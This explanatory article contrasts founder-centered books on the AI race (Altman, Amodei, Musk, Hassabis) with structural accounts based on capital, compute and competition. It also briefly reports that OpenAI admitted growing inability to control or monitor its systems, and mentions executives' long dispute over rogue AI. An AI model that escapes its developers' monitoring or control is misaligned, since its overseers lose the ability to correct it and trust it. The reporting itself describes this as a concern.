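# Founder-centered journalism and structural accounts of the AI industry

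## What do founder-centered and structural accounts disagree about?

Founder-centered accounts explain events in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry mainly through the character, motives and decisions of a few named leaders, while structural accounts focus mainly on conditions that any leader would face, such as the need for capital, dependence on computing power, and competition. Writers of both kinds want to know why companies hurry to build systems that their own leaders call dangerous.

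Two articles from 2026 start from opposite premises about whether individual motives help explain the AI industry. In *How to think about the AI gods*, written for the news site Axios in October, VandeHei (2026) sketched three men as a "survivalist", a "seller" and a "scientist". The sketches condense *The AGI Chronicles*, technology journalist Kevin Roose's book about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the mental work people do. VandeHei's premise is that "knowing what motivates each man" helps explain business strategies, public posturing and conflicts. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho*, published in April in response to a New Yorker profile of OpenAI head Sam Altman, argues that the industry will want the same scale and speed "no matter who wears the industry crown."

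Founder-centered and structural accounts disagree about what would have happened if OpenAI had had a different leader or faced different conditions. If someone else had held Altman's post while OpenAI's rivals, investors and computing bills stayed the same, a founder-centered writer would expect the company to have behaved differently in ways that matter. A structural writer would expect it to have done much the same, and so would rate Altman's replaceability (the degree to which another person in his post would have done what he did) as high. If Altman had stayed but the rivals had vanished, the structural writer would expect a large change and the founder-centered writer a smaller one. Nobody can test either case, and the outcome may have required both Altman and the conditions.

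A structural account does not require greedy or careless leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a paper on rivalry over very advanced AI, warns that fear of a competitor's lead could drive "otherwise responsible actors to cut corners."

### The companies and the people

Most founder-centered writing is about four men. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who used to work at OpenAI, runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Elon Musk invested early in DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. All four companies are frontier developers, which means they train the most capable AI models. This training takes enormous amounts of compute (chips, data centers and electricity).

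- 2010: Hassabis and his co-founders start DeepMind with the stated aim of building AGI, when hardly anyone in industry works on AI. The investor Peter Thiel later pays $2.3 million for almost half of it, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a history of the laboratory on a Chinese technology site.
- 2014: Google buys DeepMind for $650 million.
- 2015: Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
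- 2021: Amodei and several colleagues leave OpenAI and found Anthropic. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* gives their reason as concern over OpenAI's lax approach to risk, and adds the word "ostensibly".
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which reaches a million users in as little as five days, as Bove (2023), in *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways*, reported.
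- 2023: Google merges its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, into DeepMind under Hassabis. Musk starts xAI. In November OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who is back within five days.
- August 2026: Hassabis gives up the title of chief executive and becomes DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu takes over daily operations, with the next flagship model months late, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.
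- September 2026: OpenAI launches its Astra model on the 3rd, moments after admitting that it is less and less able to control or monitor its systems. On the 8th the researcher Jacob Coxon quits Anthropic, warning that AI companies are gambling with people's lives. Amodei calls for a slowdown on the 12th, and Altman, Musk and other company heads do the same. Bensinger and Seetharaman (2026), in *Ten days that changed the course of AI*, tell the sequence for Reuters.

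Writers of both kinds could accept every line of that list and still explain it differently. In Huxiu's account of DeepMind's sale, for example, Hassabis had a personal reason to sell because he was tired of going back to investors to prove his laboratory's worth. His plans also needed far more money and compute than he had, which would have given anyone in his place a reason to sell. A founder-centered writer will ask whether a more patient man would have kept the company independent, while a structural writer will doubt that patience could have made up for the shortage.

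### What counts as racing

Racing means developing or releasing AI faster, or with less care, than a company would if it had no rivals. The idea owes much to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation. They argued that competition can lead AI companies to invest less in responsible development. By this they meant testing a system for safety and security, studying its likely social effects, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project that fails the tests.

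Under this definition, speed alone is not racing. VandeHei sums up Altman's approach as "the biggest, fastest, at almost any cost." If Altman would build at that pace without competitors, then "race" is the wrong word for what OpenAI is doing. The definition also slightly favors structural accounts, because racing requires rivals and rivalry is a structural condition. Founder-centered writers can still ask why there are so many rivals (Amodei's departure from OpenAI created one of them) and why one leader answers a competitor's launch with his own while another waits.

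Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may be in a perpetual race, each trying to stay ahead of the others with no final invention to reach. Their argument assumes that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage. They concede that it may not, since latecomers can learn from the front-runner's research and sometimes do better by waiting. They also assume that companies are motivated only by profit. They say they do not believe this but chose it as a worst case, and they warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling.

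"Racing" has another meaning in debates about national strategy. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) criticize the view that a country, usually the United States, should race to AGI out of self-interest. That race does have a goal, an AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. A reader can reject this policy and still think that competition leaves Google or Anthropic little choice about its pace.

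### Accounts, frames and the works in between

Founder-centered and structural accounts are ends of a scale, and much writing falls between them. VandeHei's article is close to the founder-centered end, yet he makes a structural claim when he describes Hassabis as "forced to sprint in a race he didn't want." Bensinger and Seetharaman credit a 27-year-old researcher's viral posts with upending the industry, but they also attribute the breakneck pace of releases partly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. An earlier article, Jacobin's *Sam Altman’s AI Empire Relies on Brutal Labor Exploitation* (2025), names one man in its headline, but its argument is about the power of the tech giants.

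Headlines like that one make it useful to distinguish an account from a frame. An account is a claim about causes, which can be true or false. A frame is the selection and emphasis by which a report suggests what a problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally, what would remedy it and who should act. This definition comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), which adds that a text may do only some of these things.

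Entman's best-known illustration is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Seventy-two percent chose the certain program. When the researchers described the same program as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it. Entman cautions, though, that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced any reader.

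News researchers distinguish an episodic frame, which presents an issue through particular people or events, from a thematic frame, which presents it through trends, institutions and background conditions. Founder profiles are nearly always episodic, but their argument need not be founder-centered. A reporter can follow one executive through a bad week to show what investors demand of every executive. Publicity for Roose's book shows how much the emphasis can vary for the same material. Here & Now's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) has the feuds "driving the AI race" in its headline, while KQED's *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026) puts the money first.

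In a checklist for reporters, the journalism organization Resolve Philly (2022) asks whether a story obscures systemic causes by dwelling on personal responsibility, and whether it obscures who is accountable by leaving out the cause altogether. Coverage of AI can have either problem.

### Cause, blame and remedy

Writers on the AI race often fail to distinguish what caused it, who is to blame for it, and what would stop it. Entman lists these separately, and the answers can differ.

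In September 2026, for example, the heads of rival companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that the leading startups could in theory slow their own progress at any time, but lists several obstacles: competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and a White House that does not want to lose the country's edge over China. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI said it would hold off for the year.

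Someone who accepts that list has given a structural answer about cause. The same person can still blame Altman, Amodei and Musk, because each of them could have slowed down but kept building, and the pressure that explains this choice doesn't excuse it. The remedy may lie with people who neither caused the race nor deserve most of the blame for it. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic promised to do this unilaterally, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. The rest of Amodei's plan depends on others. It calls for companies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress with help from democratic governments, and eventually for agreements with authoritarian governments. Legislators could write such limits into law even if they did nothing to start the race.

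Conversely, even if personal feuds started the race, a reconciliation between Altman and Amodei would not necessarily end it, because each company now has its own investors, customers and competitors.

An answer to one of these questions can also be mistaken for an answer to all of them. The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King* recounts a television interview in which the journalist Rebecca Jarvis asked Altman who should be responsible for putting guardrails on ChatGPT. "Society should," he replied. His reply covers who should fix the problem, but not who created the need for guardrails or whether OpenAI should have released the product before anyone had built them. Scholars use "attribution of responsibility" for a person's judgment of who caused a problem or who ought to fix it, and a single survey question about who is "responsible" can also fail to separate the two.

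### Belief in AGI as an explanation

Many people in the industry share a conviction that AGI is coming and will transform the world, which neither personality nor money fully explains. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) puts that conviction in the headline. Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote the OpenAI history *Empire of AI*, also gives it a large role. In Scientific American's interview *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she calls the quest for AGI "a faith-based idea" and compares the companies to colonial empires, which in her view fused capitalism with ideology. For Hao, then, ideology works together with the pursuit of money and power.

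Her word "faith" implies both that the belief moves people to act and that it lacks scientific support. For the second claim, she cites a survey in which roughly 75 percent of long-standing AI researchers not paid by industry doubted that the field was on a path to AGI. The explanation needs only the first claim, because people act on well-founded beliefs as readily as on unfounded ones. This matters because the second claim has become harder to defend. Bensinger and Seetharaman report that by September 2026 researchers were warning that AGI could arrive in as few as three years.

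A writer can explain this story through the people in it. VandeHei does so when he credits Altman with an "unshakable belief in limitless scaling", where scaling means improving models by making them bigger and training them with more data and compute. Hao found it "really hard to figure out" whether Altman believes in AGI's promise or has merely found other people's belief useful. This difference matters a lot to a founder-centered account, because a believer and an opportunist would behave differently once the belief stopped being useful.

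It matters much less if the belief belongs to the institution. Hao describes quasi-religious movements that have grown up around the ideas that AGI could solve all of humanity's problems or kill everyone. A company can hire from such movements, raise money on their predictions and set its goals by them, whatever its chief executive privately thinks. In a small example from Anthropic, Amodei used to give every new employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Richard Rhodes's history of the Manhattan Project, according to VandeHei. VandeHei presents this as a clue to Amodei's worries about catastrophe, but it also shows how a company teaches recruits to see their work. Recruits who adopt that view will still hold it under the next chief executive. Replacing a leader would then change little, because the most likely successors already share the belief.

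## How do books about Altman, Musk and Hassabis explain the race?

Six books tell the history of the race mainly through the people in it. Most trace the race to quarrels between people who once worked together or backed one another's companies.

### The six books

Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, published *Genius Makers* in 2021, before ChatGPT. The book draws on years of interviews across the field. Its main characters are researchers rather than chief executives. It opens with an auction in December 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, sold the tiny company he had formed with two students. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid. Hinton stopped the bidding when Google reached $44 million, because he wanted to work there. Metz credits the AI boom to a few stubborn scientists who kept working on neural networks when most colleagues thought them hopeless, and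 then to the companies that competed to hire them.

For *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson followed Musk for two years, sat in on his meetings and interviewed his family, colleagues and enemies. Isaacson traces Musk's appetite for risk and conflict to a violent childhood in South Africa and a cruel father. Only a few chapters cover AI.

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist who had covered DeepMind for years, tells the stories of Altman and Hassabis side by side in *Supremacy* (2024). In her account, both set out to build AGI for the good of humanity, but Altman came to depend on Microsoft and Hassabis on Google, and the companies' commercial aims prevailed. Of the six books, hers is the closest to a structural account.

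Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal wrote *The Optimist* (2025) with the cooperation of Altman, his family and his friends. The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* calls it the authorized version, though "no hagiography", and contrasts it with Hao's *Empire of AI*, whose author OpenAI kept at arm's length. Hagey mainly argues that Altman's character has hardly changed since his youth and that OpenAI's troubles follow from it.

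Sebastian Mallaby spent three years on *The Infinity Machine* (2026) and talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the podcast Unsupervised Learning. He also interviewed more than a hundred other people, including Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who left on bad terms. He claims that a "remarkably small number of people" are bringing machine intelligence into existence, in a line quoted in the book's announcement by the Council on Foreign Relations, where he is a fellow.

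Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* came out in October 2026. He interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat logs, according to *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. An extract in The Atlantic, the part that drew the most attention, attributes the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic to a collapse of trust between Amodei and Altman.

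### The explanation they share

These writers differ in sympathy and emphasis, but they explain the race in much the same way. A leader's strong trait or grievance leads him to found a company, refuse an offer or release a product early, when he could have chosen otherwise. A rival sees this as a threat or a betrayal and responds, which gives everyone a new reason to hurry.

To support such an explanation, a writer has to show that the leader had the motive and that it changed the decision. Emails and interviews can provide much of that evidence. The writer also has to show that the rival would have behaved differently if the leader had decided otherwise. This is a claim about something that never happened, and biographers seldom argue for it.

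### Musk, Hassabis and the founding of OpenAI

Musk recognized Hassabis's talent early. He also bragged about his investment in DeepMind to Google's co-founder Larry Page, which may have helped prompt Google to buy the company, according to *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's book posted on the forum LessWrong. Musk and Page then fell out over AI. Page thought it "speciesist" to worry about machines replacing humanity, and Musk was appalled.

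In early 2014 Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself. Hassabis chose Google, mainly because Google could credibly promise enough compute. He also turned down a higher offer from Facebook after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, who couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

Hassabis still hoped to bring the best AI developers together in a single team, something like the Manhattan Project. In 2015 DeepMind's safety board met at SpaceX, where Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard the laboratory's plans. That December, OpenAI announced its existence, with both men among its backers. Mallaby writes that they had used what they heard to "double-cross" Hassabis. The passage describes Hassabis's anger, so it is hard to tell whether that verdict is his or Mallaby's.

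The biographers disagree about Musk's motives. Mallaby portrays him as bitter that DeepMind had spurned him and wanting nobody to build AI if he couldn't. Isaacson portrays him as afraid that Google would control the most powerful technology in history under a founder who didn't mind if it replaced people. Each biographer is kinder to the man who gave him more time. Musk may have felt both fear and resentment, but his later conduct makes it hard to believe that fear of corporate control was his only motive. The LessWrong reviewer finds that fear strange to read about now that Musk has merged his own AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate, and wonders whether some of it was specific to Google.

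The auction Metz describes suggests that there would have been a race without this quarrel. In it, four companies competed to hire three people, more than a year before Musk's bid for DeepMind. Facebook and Baidu had also opened AI laboratories before OpenAI existed. The quarrel does explain why OpenAI was founded and why it defined itself against Google. It also helps explain why the challenger was a new laboratory with no search business to protect, which may have let it release products sooner than an established company would have.

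### The Amodeis' break with Altman

The founding of Anthropic is the best documented of the three episodes, because two sets of reporters covered it in detail. Hagey and her colleague Berber Jin wrote an account for the Wall Street Journal, and the Greek newspaper To Vima republished it. Roose's account appeared in The Atlantic, and 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* summarized it for a Chinese financial site.

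Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016. The next year Musk, then its main funder, asked for a list of every employee's contributions, and OpenAI dismissed between 10 and 20 percent of its staff of 60. Amodei thought this needlessly cruel. Musk then began to withdraw, and money was short. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever considered raising funds from governments in return for rights to AGI, reasoning that states would eventually take the technology from private companies anyway. When Amodei asked which governments, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei considered quitting. In December 2017 he wrote to his colleagues that the plan would intensify an arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

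Accounts of this "Countries" plan differ in ways that affect how bad it looks. 量子位 describes an international alliance to develop AGI and share its benefits, and says the plan turned into a contest for priority access. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) also describes a plan for access. In 龙's version, Brockman and Sutskever wanted to hold an auction. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

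Musk left in early 2018, and Amodei agreed to stay after Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Amodei soon learned that Altman had told the two men that they could fire him if he did a bad job. Amodei began to record times when he thought Altman had misled him. One concerned OpenAI's charter, which said the lab should stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. While OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, Amodei insisted that Microsoft must not be able to veto a merger with such a project. Altman told him that Microsoft wouldn't agree. Amodei concluded that Altman had either conceded the point to get the deal or never raised it, and had then lied about it.

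Much of the fighting was about ordinary office matters. Amodei and his sister Daniela kept Brockman off the language-model project, which he badly wanted to join. Amodei was angry when he learned that Altman and Brockman were going to see Barack Obama without him. In November 2019 Altman emailed the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. A few months later Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and said that another executive had told him so. Daniela called in the executive, who denied it, and Altman then denied having said it.

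The two accounts of the final negotiation in late 2020 differ in emphasis. According to Roose, Amodei asked for a safety team with a veto over product releases. Hagey and Jin write that he refused to stay unless he reported directly to the board, and that he said he could no longer work with Brockman. He may well have asked for all of it, but someone who read only Roose would conclude that Anthropic came out of a dispute over safety, rather than the dispute over power that Hagey and Jin describe. In December Amodei and six colleagues announced their departure at a staff video meeting, and OpenAI cut off their accounts before the meeting ended.

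Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in early 2022 and, by its own later account, held it back to do safety research. In mid-November, rumors of the chatbot reached OpenAI. According to four people cited in a Reuters article carried by Daily Sabah, Altman immediately told staff to rush out a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Mallaby treats the rumor of an imminent Anthropic launch as false. Once consumers embraced ChatGPT, he writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled", and five months later Hassabis told him this was "wartime".

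The reporting offers a rare clue to what would have happened without the rivalry between Altman and Amodei. OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, about four months after the actual launch. Bringing the launch forward by that much is a real but modest effect. The Reuters reporters go much further and call the tension between the two men "the driving force" in today's biggest technological revolution. To support that claim, they would need evidence that the early launch had lasting consequences, or that OpenAI would have moved more slowly if Amodei had stayed. The second is possible, but he wrote a 26-page internal paper in 2017 arguing that larger models would be more intelligent, and his team built GPT-2 and GPT-3.

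### Musk's exit, the pause letter and xAI

When Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, the company said publicly that this was to avoid a conflict with Tesla's work on AI. According to Isaacson, Musk had decided that OpenAI was falling behind Google and proposed folding it into Tesla, but Altman and the others refused. Musk had helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, but his departure left it short of money and more dependent on another giant corporation. By the summer of 2019, OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft.

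Isaacson writes that in February 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Musk summoned Altman to Twitter's offices and challenged him to justify turning a nonprofit funded by donations into a business. On March 9, a company called X.AI was registered in Nevada with Musk as its director. Musk also signed an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, dated March 22, that called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He announced xAI in July, and the company released its chatbot, Grok, in November.

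The registration came thirteen days before the date on the letter, so Musk cannot have decided to start a company only after seeing that nobody would agree to a pause. He may have wanted time to catch up. He may also have been afraid of AI and started the company as a hedge in case nobody agreed to pause. Isaacson takes the fear seriously, but his main source for it is Musk.

Whatever his motive, Musk's decision to start xAI in 2023 probably affected the race less than his decision to back OpenAI in 2015. By then ChatGPT had shown how popular a chatbot could be, and Google, Meta and many new companies were already trying to catch up when xAI joined them as another well-funded competitor.

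### What biographers can find out

Nearly everything the public knows about Altman's conflicting assurances, the Countries plan and the quarrel over the charter comes from reporters who persuaded people to talk or show them emails. A company's accounts can show what it spent on chips, but not what its chief executive promised two colleagues on different days.

This kind of reporting can also establish what people knew about AI's dangers. Mallaby recounts a conversation at the Royal Society in London in which Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". NPR, introducing Roose's book, notes that the executives behind the technology have been fighting about the possibility of rogue AI for a decade or more. This evidence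 doesn't explain the race by itself, since knowing about a danger is not a reason to pursue it, but it makes it hard for anyone involved to claim ignorance.

Reporters can also find out which alternatives leaders rejected. If Amodei really proposed a safety veto and Altman refused it, then OpenAI had a more cautious option in 2020. Structural writers sometimes describe companies as though they never faced such choices.

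Hagey's book allows a rough comparison of Altman's conduct across companies. At Loopt, his location-sharing startup, senior managers complained to the board that he sometimes said things that weren't true, and a dozen of them later wanted him replaced as chief executive. At Y Combinator, the startup incubator he ran next, colleagues felt that he broke their trust. Transformer's *Book Review* calls this consistency over decades the most striking thing in the book. The complaints stayed much the same while the businesses, investors and rivals changed, which is decent evidence that the conduct comes from Altman and not from the AI industry.

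Hagey's evidence is weaker on the question of OpenAI's speed. The Economist notes that some of the traits that nearly wrecked the company also helped it amass money and computing power. Loopt's investors stayed loyal to Altman despite the complaints about him. If investors tend to reward founders like him, his replacement might have been someone similar, and a writer who favors a structural explanation could accept all of Hagey's evidence without giving it up.

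### Where the method is weak

Biographers and their sources know how the story ends, which can make early events seem more significant than they did at the time. Altman told Hagey that as a child in St. Louis he already thought computers would someday learn to think. Plenty of other children who liked computers thought so too, but nobody interviews those who went into unrelated careers. Brockman remembers arguing with Amodei in a shared house in early 2016 about whether to tell the whole American public how fast AI was developing or to tell the government first. He came to see this as a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic only years later.

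Many sources also hold grudges. Amodei's group and OpenAI agreed when they parted not to disparage each other in public, so private conversations with reporters were an obvious way to air complaints. By 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares, and Anthropic was presenting itself internally as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. Amodei has called OpenAI "evil" on Anthropic's internal chat, while people at OpenAI describe the Amodeis as power-hungry hypocrites who warn about AI while speeding up its development. Each side benefits if a bestseller adopts its version of events. Transformer's reviewer notes that Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book. That makes the shared account more credible, but two reporters who talk to the same small group of people will also repeat some of those people's mistakes.

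Isaacson's biography of Musk shows the dependence on access most clearly. Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea during a Ukrainian attack. After publication, Musk said the service had never been active there, and Isaacson issued a correction. Isaacson had two years of access to Musk, but he had misunderstood something Musk told him.

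Reviewers disagree about how far Mallaby's access to Hassabis affected his judgment. The Wire's reviewers admire the book but think his admiration "sometimes tips into advocacy". They find his portrait of Altman less nuanced than that of Hassabis, and say his treatment of Suleyman seems prejudged. The LessWrong reviewer thought much more highly of Suleyman after reading the same pages. Reviewers also disagree about Hagey's portrait of Altman. Transformer finds it damning, though it thinks she is sometimes too quick to give him the last word, while The Economist thinks she explains away some of his behavior as dislike of conflict and Silicon Valley habit.

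A biographer also tends to leave out what his subject never encountered. Greenstein (2026), in *Book review*, praises Mallaby for showing how contingent and improbable modern AI was, but finds the public agencies that fund science missing from his account. In 2009 the US National Science Foundation gave the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li half a million dollars when no one else would fund her. Her image collection, ImageNet, then helped Hinton and his students make their 2012 breakthrough. Hassabis got nothing from the British equivalent and had to look for private money. The Wire's reviewers add that Mallaby largely leaves out the workers who label data and review the models' output.

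The most serious weakness is that none of the six writers systematically compares a leader with others who faced the same choice. The disagreement over DeepMind's sale shows why this matters. Greenstein thinks that AGI research needed money and infrastructure that only a handful of companies could provide, and finds it "difficult to imagine an alternative path". The LessWrong reviewer replies, in effect, that staying independent was hard but possible, since OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money as independent companies. This reply is weaker than it looks. In 2014 investors had not yet seen ChatGPT succeed, and even Peter Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind because it had become too expensive. OpenAI itself turned to Microsoft less than four years after it was founded. The reviewer is still right to ask whether DeepMind could have stayed independent, but interviews, whether Mallaby's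 or anyone else's, can't settle that question.

### Leaders under constraint

The biographers supply considerable evidence for the structural side. After the sale to Google, Hassabis spent more than two years trying to make DeepMind a semi-independent company with its own oversight board, made up of three groups of three. He also had a $1 billion plan for leaving Google. He met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about it in January 2017. *When Sundar Pichai made it clear to Demis Hassabis* recounts that Pichai refused, arguing that AI was too central to Google's core business to spin out.

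Mallaby then describes other failures. The review panel for DeepMind's health work, OpenAI's nonprofit board and the international summit at Bletchley Park all disappointed people who had hoped they would restrain AI, and Hassabis never got the international laboratory he wanted for overseeing the last steps to AGI. Different people ran these efforts, in a company, a nonprofit and a government, so it's difficult to blame one man's temperament for all of them. Hassabis used to believe that a single laboratory could handle safety on its own, and he now thinks that only governments can solve the problem. He told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026).

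Mallaby leans toward the view that a race was inevitable. At one point he writes that rivalry between the United States and China made it almost impossible to stop the competition among American companies, though he may only be reporting what Hassabis thinks. The LessWrong reviewer objects that in most of Mallaby's own story, Altman and Musk trigger the race for reasons unrelated to China, and suspects that China is a rationalization. The reviewer has the stronger argument about the race's origins, since nothing in the story of the DeepMind bid or the SpaceX meeting depends on China. Whether the companies could stop now is a separate question. The reviewer points out that states more hostile to each other than the United States and China have signed nuclear treaties. This is an argument that governments could agree, but it leaves open what a company should do until they have.

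Roose's material on Anthropic raises the same difficulty about a founder who wanted to do things differently. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a memo arguing that an AI company should ideally be 75 percent "public good" and 25 percent "market". In 2021 he imagined a safety lab of about 50 people and guessed that AGI would cost about $10 billion to build. By the winter of 2025 Anthropic had thousands of employees, and it was soon heading for a share offering that would value it at nearly a trillion dollars. Daniela Amodei has described this growth as a kind of disaster of success, in which the company could lose everything at any moment and might be making things worse by accident.

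She may be right, but leaders have an interest in describing themselves as trapped. Amodei compares himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who urged colleagues to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret and later drafted the letter that led to the Manhattan Project. In VandeHei's summary of Roose, Szilard decided that America had no choice but to build the bomb or lose to Nazi Germany. A founder who tells that story about himself both explains and excuses his conduct. A biographer who has spent thirty hours with him, or hopes for another interview, needs evidence from outside the conversation before accepting that there was no choice. That evidence includes what the company's investors demanded, what its compute cost, and what happened to companies that refused to hurry.

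## How do capital and compute explain the race?

Founders who say they had no choice usually point to money or to rivals. Political economists, who study how ownership and markets distribute power, explain the race mainly through the money. Their argument has four steps:

1. Larger models trained on more data perform better, so a company that wants the best model needs more compute than it used for the last one.
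2. That compute costs more than a young laboratory can earn or collect in donations, so it takes money from investors or from cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power.
3. Investors and cloud providers expect revenue and growth in return.
4. A laboratory that has promised revenue and growth releases products sooner, and its board or founder can refuse less.

The argument that capital and compute drive the race implies that leaders are highly replaceable, because a new chief executive would inherit the same bills. The costs are easier to document than their effect on decisions, since companies publish what they owe but rarely explain why they chose a launch date.

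### Who makes the argument

In a short article published two weeks after Altman's return to OpenAI, *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*, Kak, Myers West and Whittaker (2023) wrote that nearly every AI startup trains its systems on the computers of Microsoft, Amazon or Google and needs the same companies to reach customers. They accused these companies of "releasing systems before they're ready" to keep their dominant position. *Silicon Landlords*, an essay in The Nation about the article, contrasts this dependence with earlier decades, when universities and government agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, paid for much of the field.

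Kak and Myers West lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. *Artificial Power* (AI Now Institute, 2025) dates the change to around 2012, when researchers found that applying more data and compute to existing algorithms produced large improvements. The companies that already had both quickly hired people who knew how to use them. AI Now thinks it is no coincidence that the "bigger-is-better" approach came to dominate, since it rewards those companies for what they already own. These companies also earn money each time someone uses a chatbot that runs on their machines, even if the chatbot's maker never turns a profit.

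The economist Cecilia Rikap asks how one company can control another without owning it. In *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, a study for the British think tank Common Wealth with data up to early 2024, she compares the arrangement to a franchise. A franchisee owns the shop, but the franchisor owns the brand, sets the rules and takes a share of the sales. Cloud providers get similar power over startups by investing in them, hiring scarce experts and giving out cloud credits, which are computing vouchers that only the issuing provider accepts. Rikap calls OpenAI a "satellite" of Microsoft. Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026) reports her broader view that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with about 65 percent of the public cloud market, rule modern capitalism.

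In *Silicon Empires*, Nick Srnicek, who teaches digital economy at King's College London, pays more attention to differences between companies. He divides the industry into chips, cloud infrastructure, models and applications. According to *AI interregnum*, Čerkez's (2026) review of the book, Nvidia has up to 92 percent of the market for the graphics chips that AI needs, and three companies dominate the cloud, but as many as 96 organizations released models in 2023. Srnicek describes a different strategy for each large company. Amazon rents infrastructure to as many customers as possible, while OpenAI builds the most advanced general models to attract a mass of users. Google builds AI into products for particular industries, and Meta gives models away.

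Rikap sees the laboratories as subordinate to the cloud giants, which make the important decisions, while Srnicek thinks they have interests of their own and fight for them. According to Public Seminar (2026), Srnicek explains Washington's reversals on selling advanced chips to China as the result of a contest between Nvidia, which wants open markets for its chips, and startups such as OpenAI, which want to keep foreign rivals from getting them. Many observers would instead attribute the reversals to Donald Trump's erratic character.

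Another dispute is whether concentration is bad at all. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), an article in the Minnesota Law Review, argues that some market power may be good for AI because the prospect of gaining it encourages innovation, and that breaking it up could raise prices and lower quality in the long run. Safety complicates both positions, because a company secure in its market could test a model for longer, but Kak and colleagues describe companies that release early because they want to stay dominant.

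### What the race costs

Google's Gemini 1.0 cost $200 million in 2023, according to a figure Čerkez takes from Srnicek. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that its compute would cost around $600 billion, and by July it had raised the figure to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because a laboratory also needs compute to run its models for customers. OpenAI's projected cash burn fell to $278 billion over the same months, which suggests that it expects customers to pay for most of the increase.

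The cloud companies and Meta are spending at a similar rate. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled their forecasts of capital spending for 2026, most of which goes on data centers and the equipment inside them:

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
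| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter, the four spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over twelve months. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow for the quarter.

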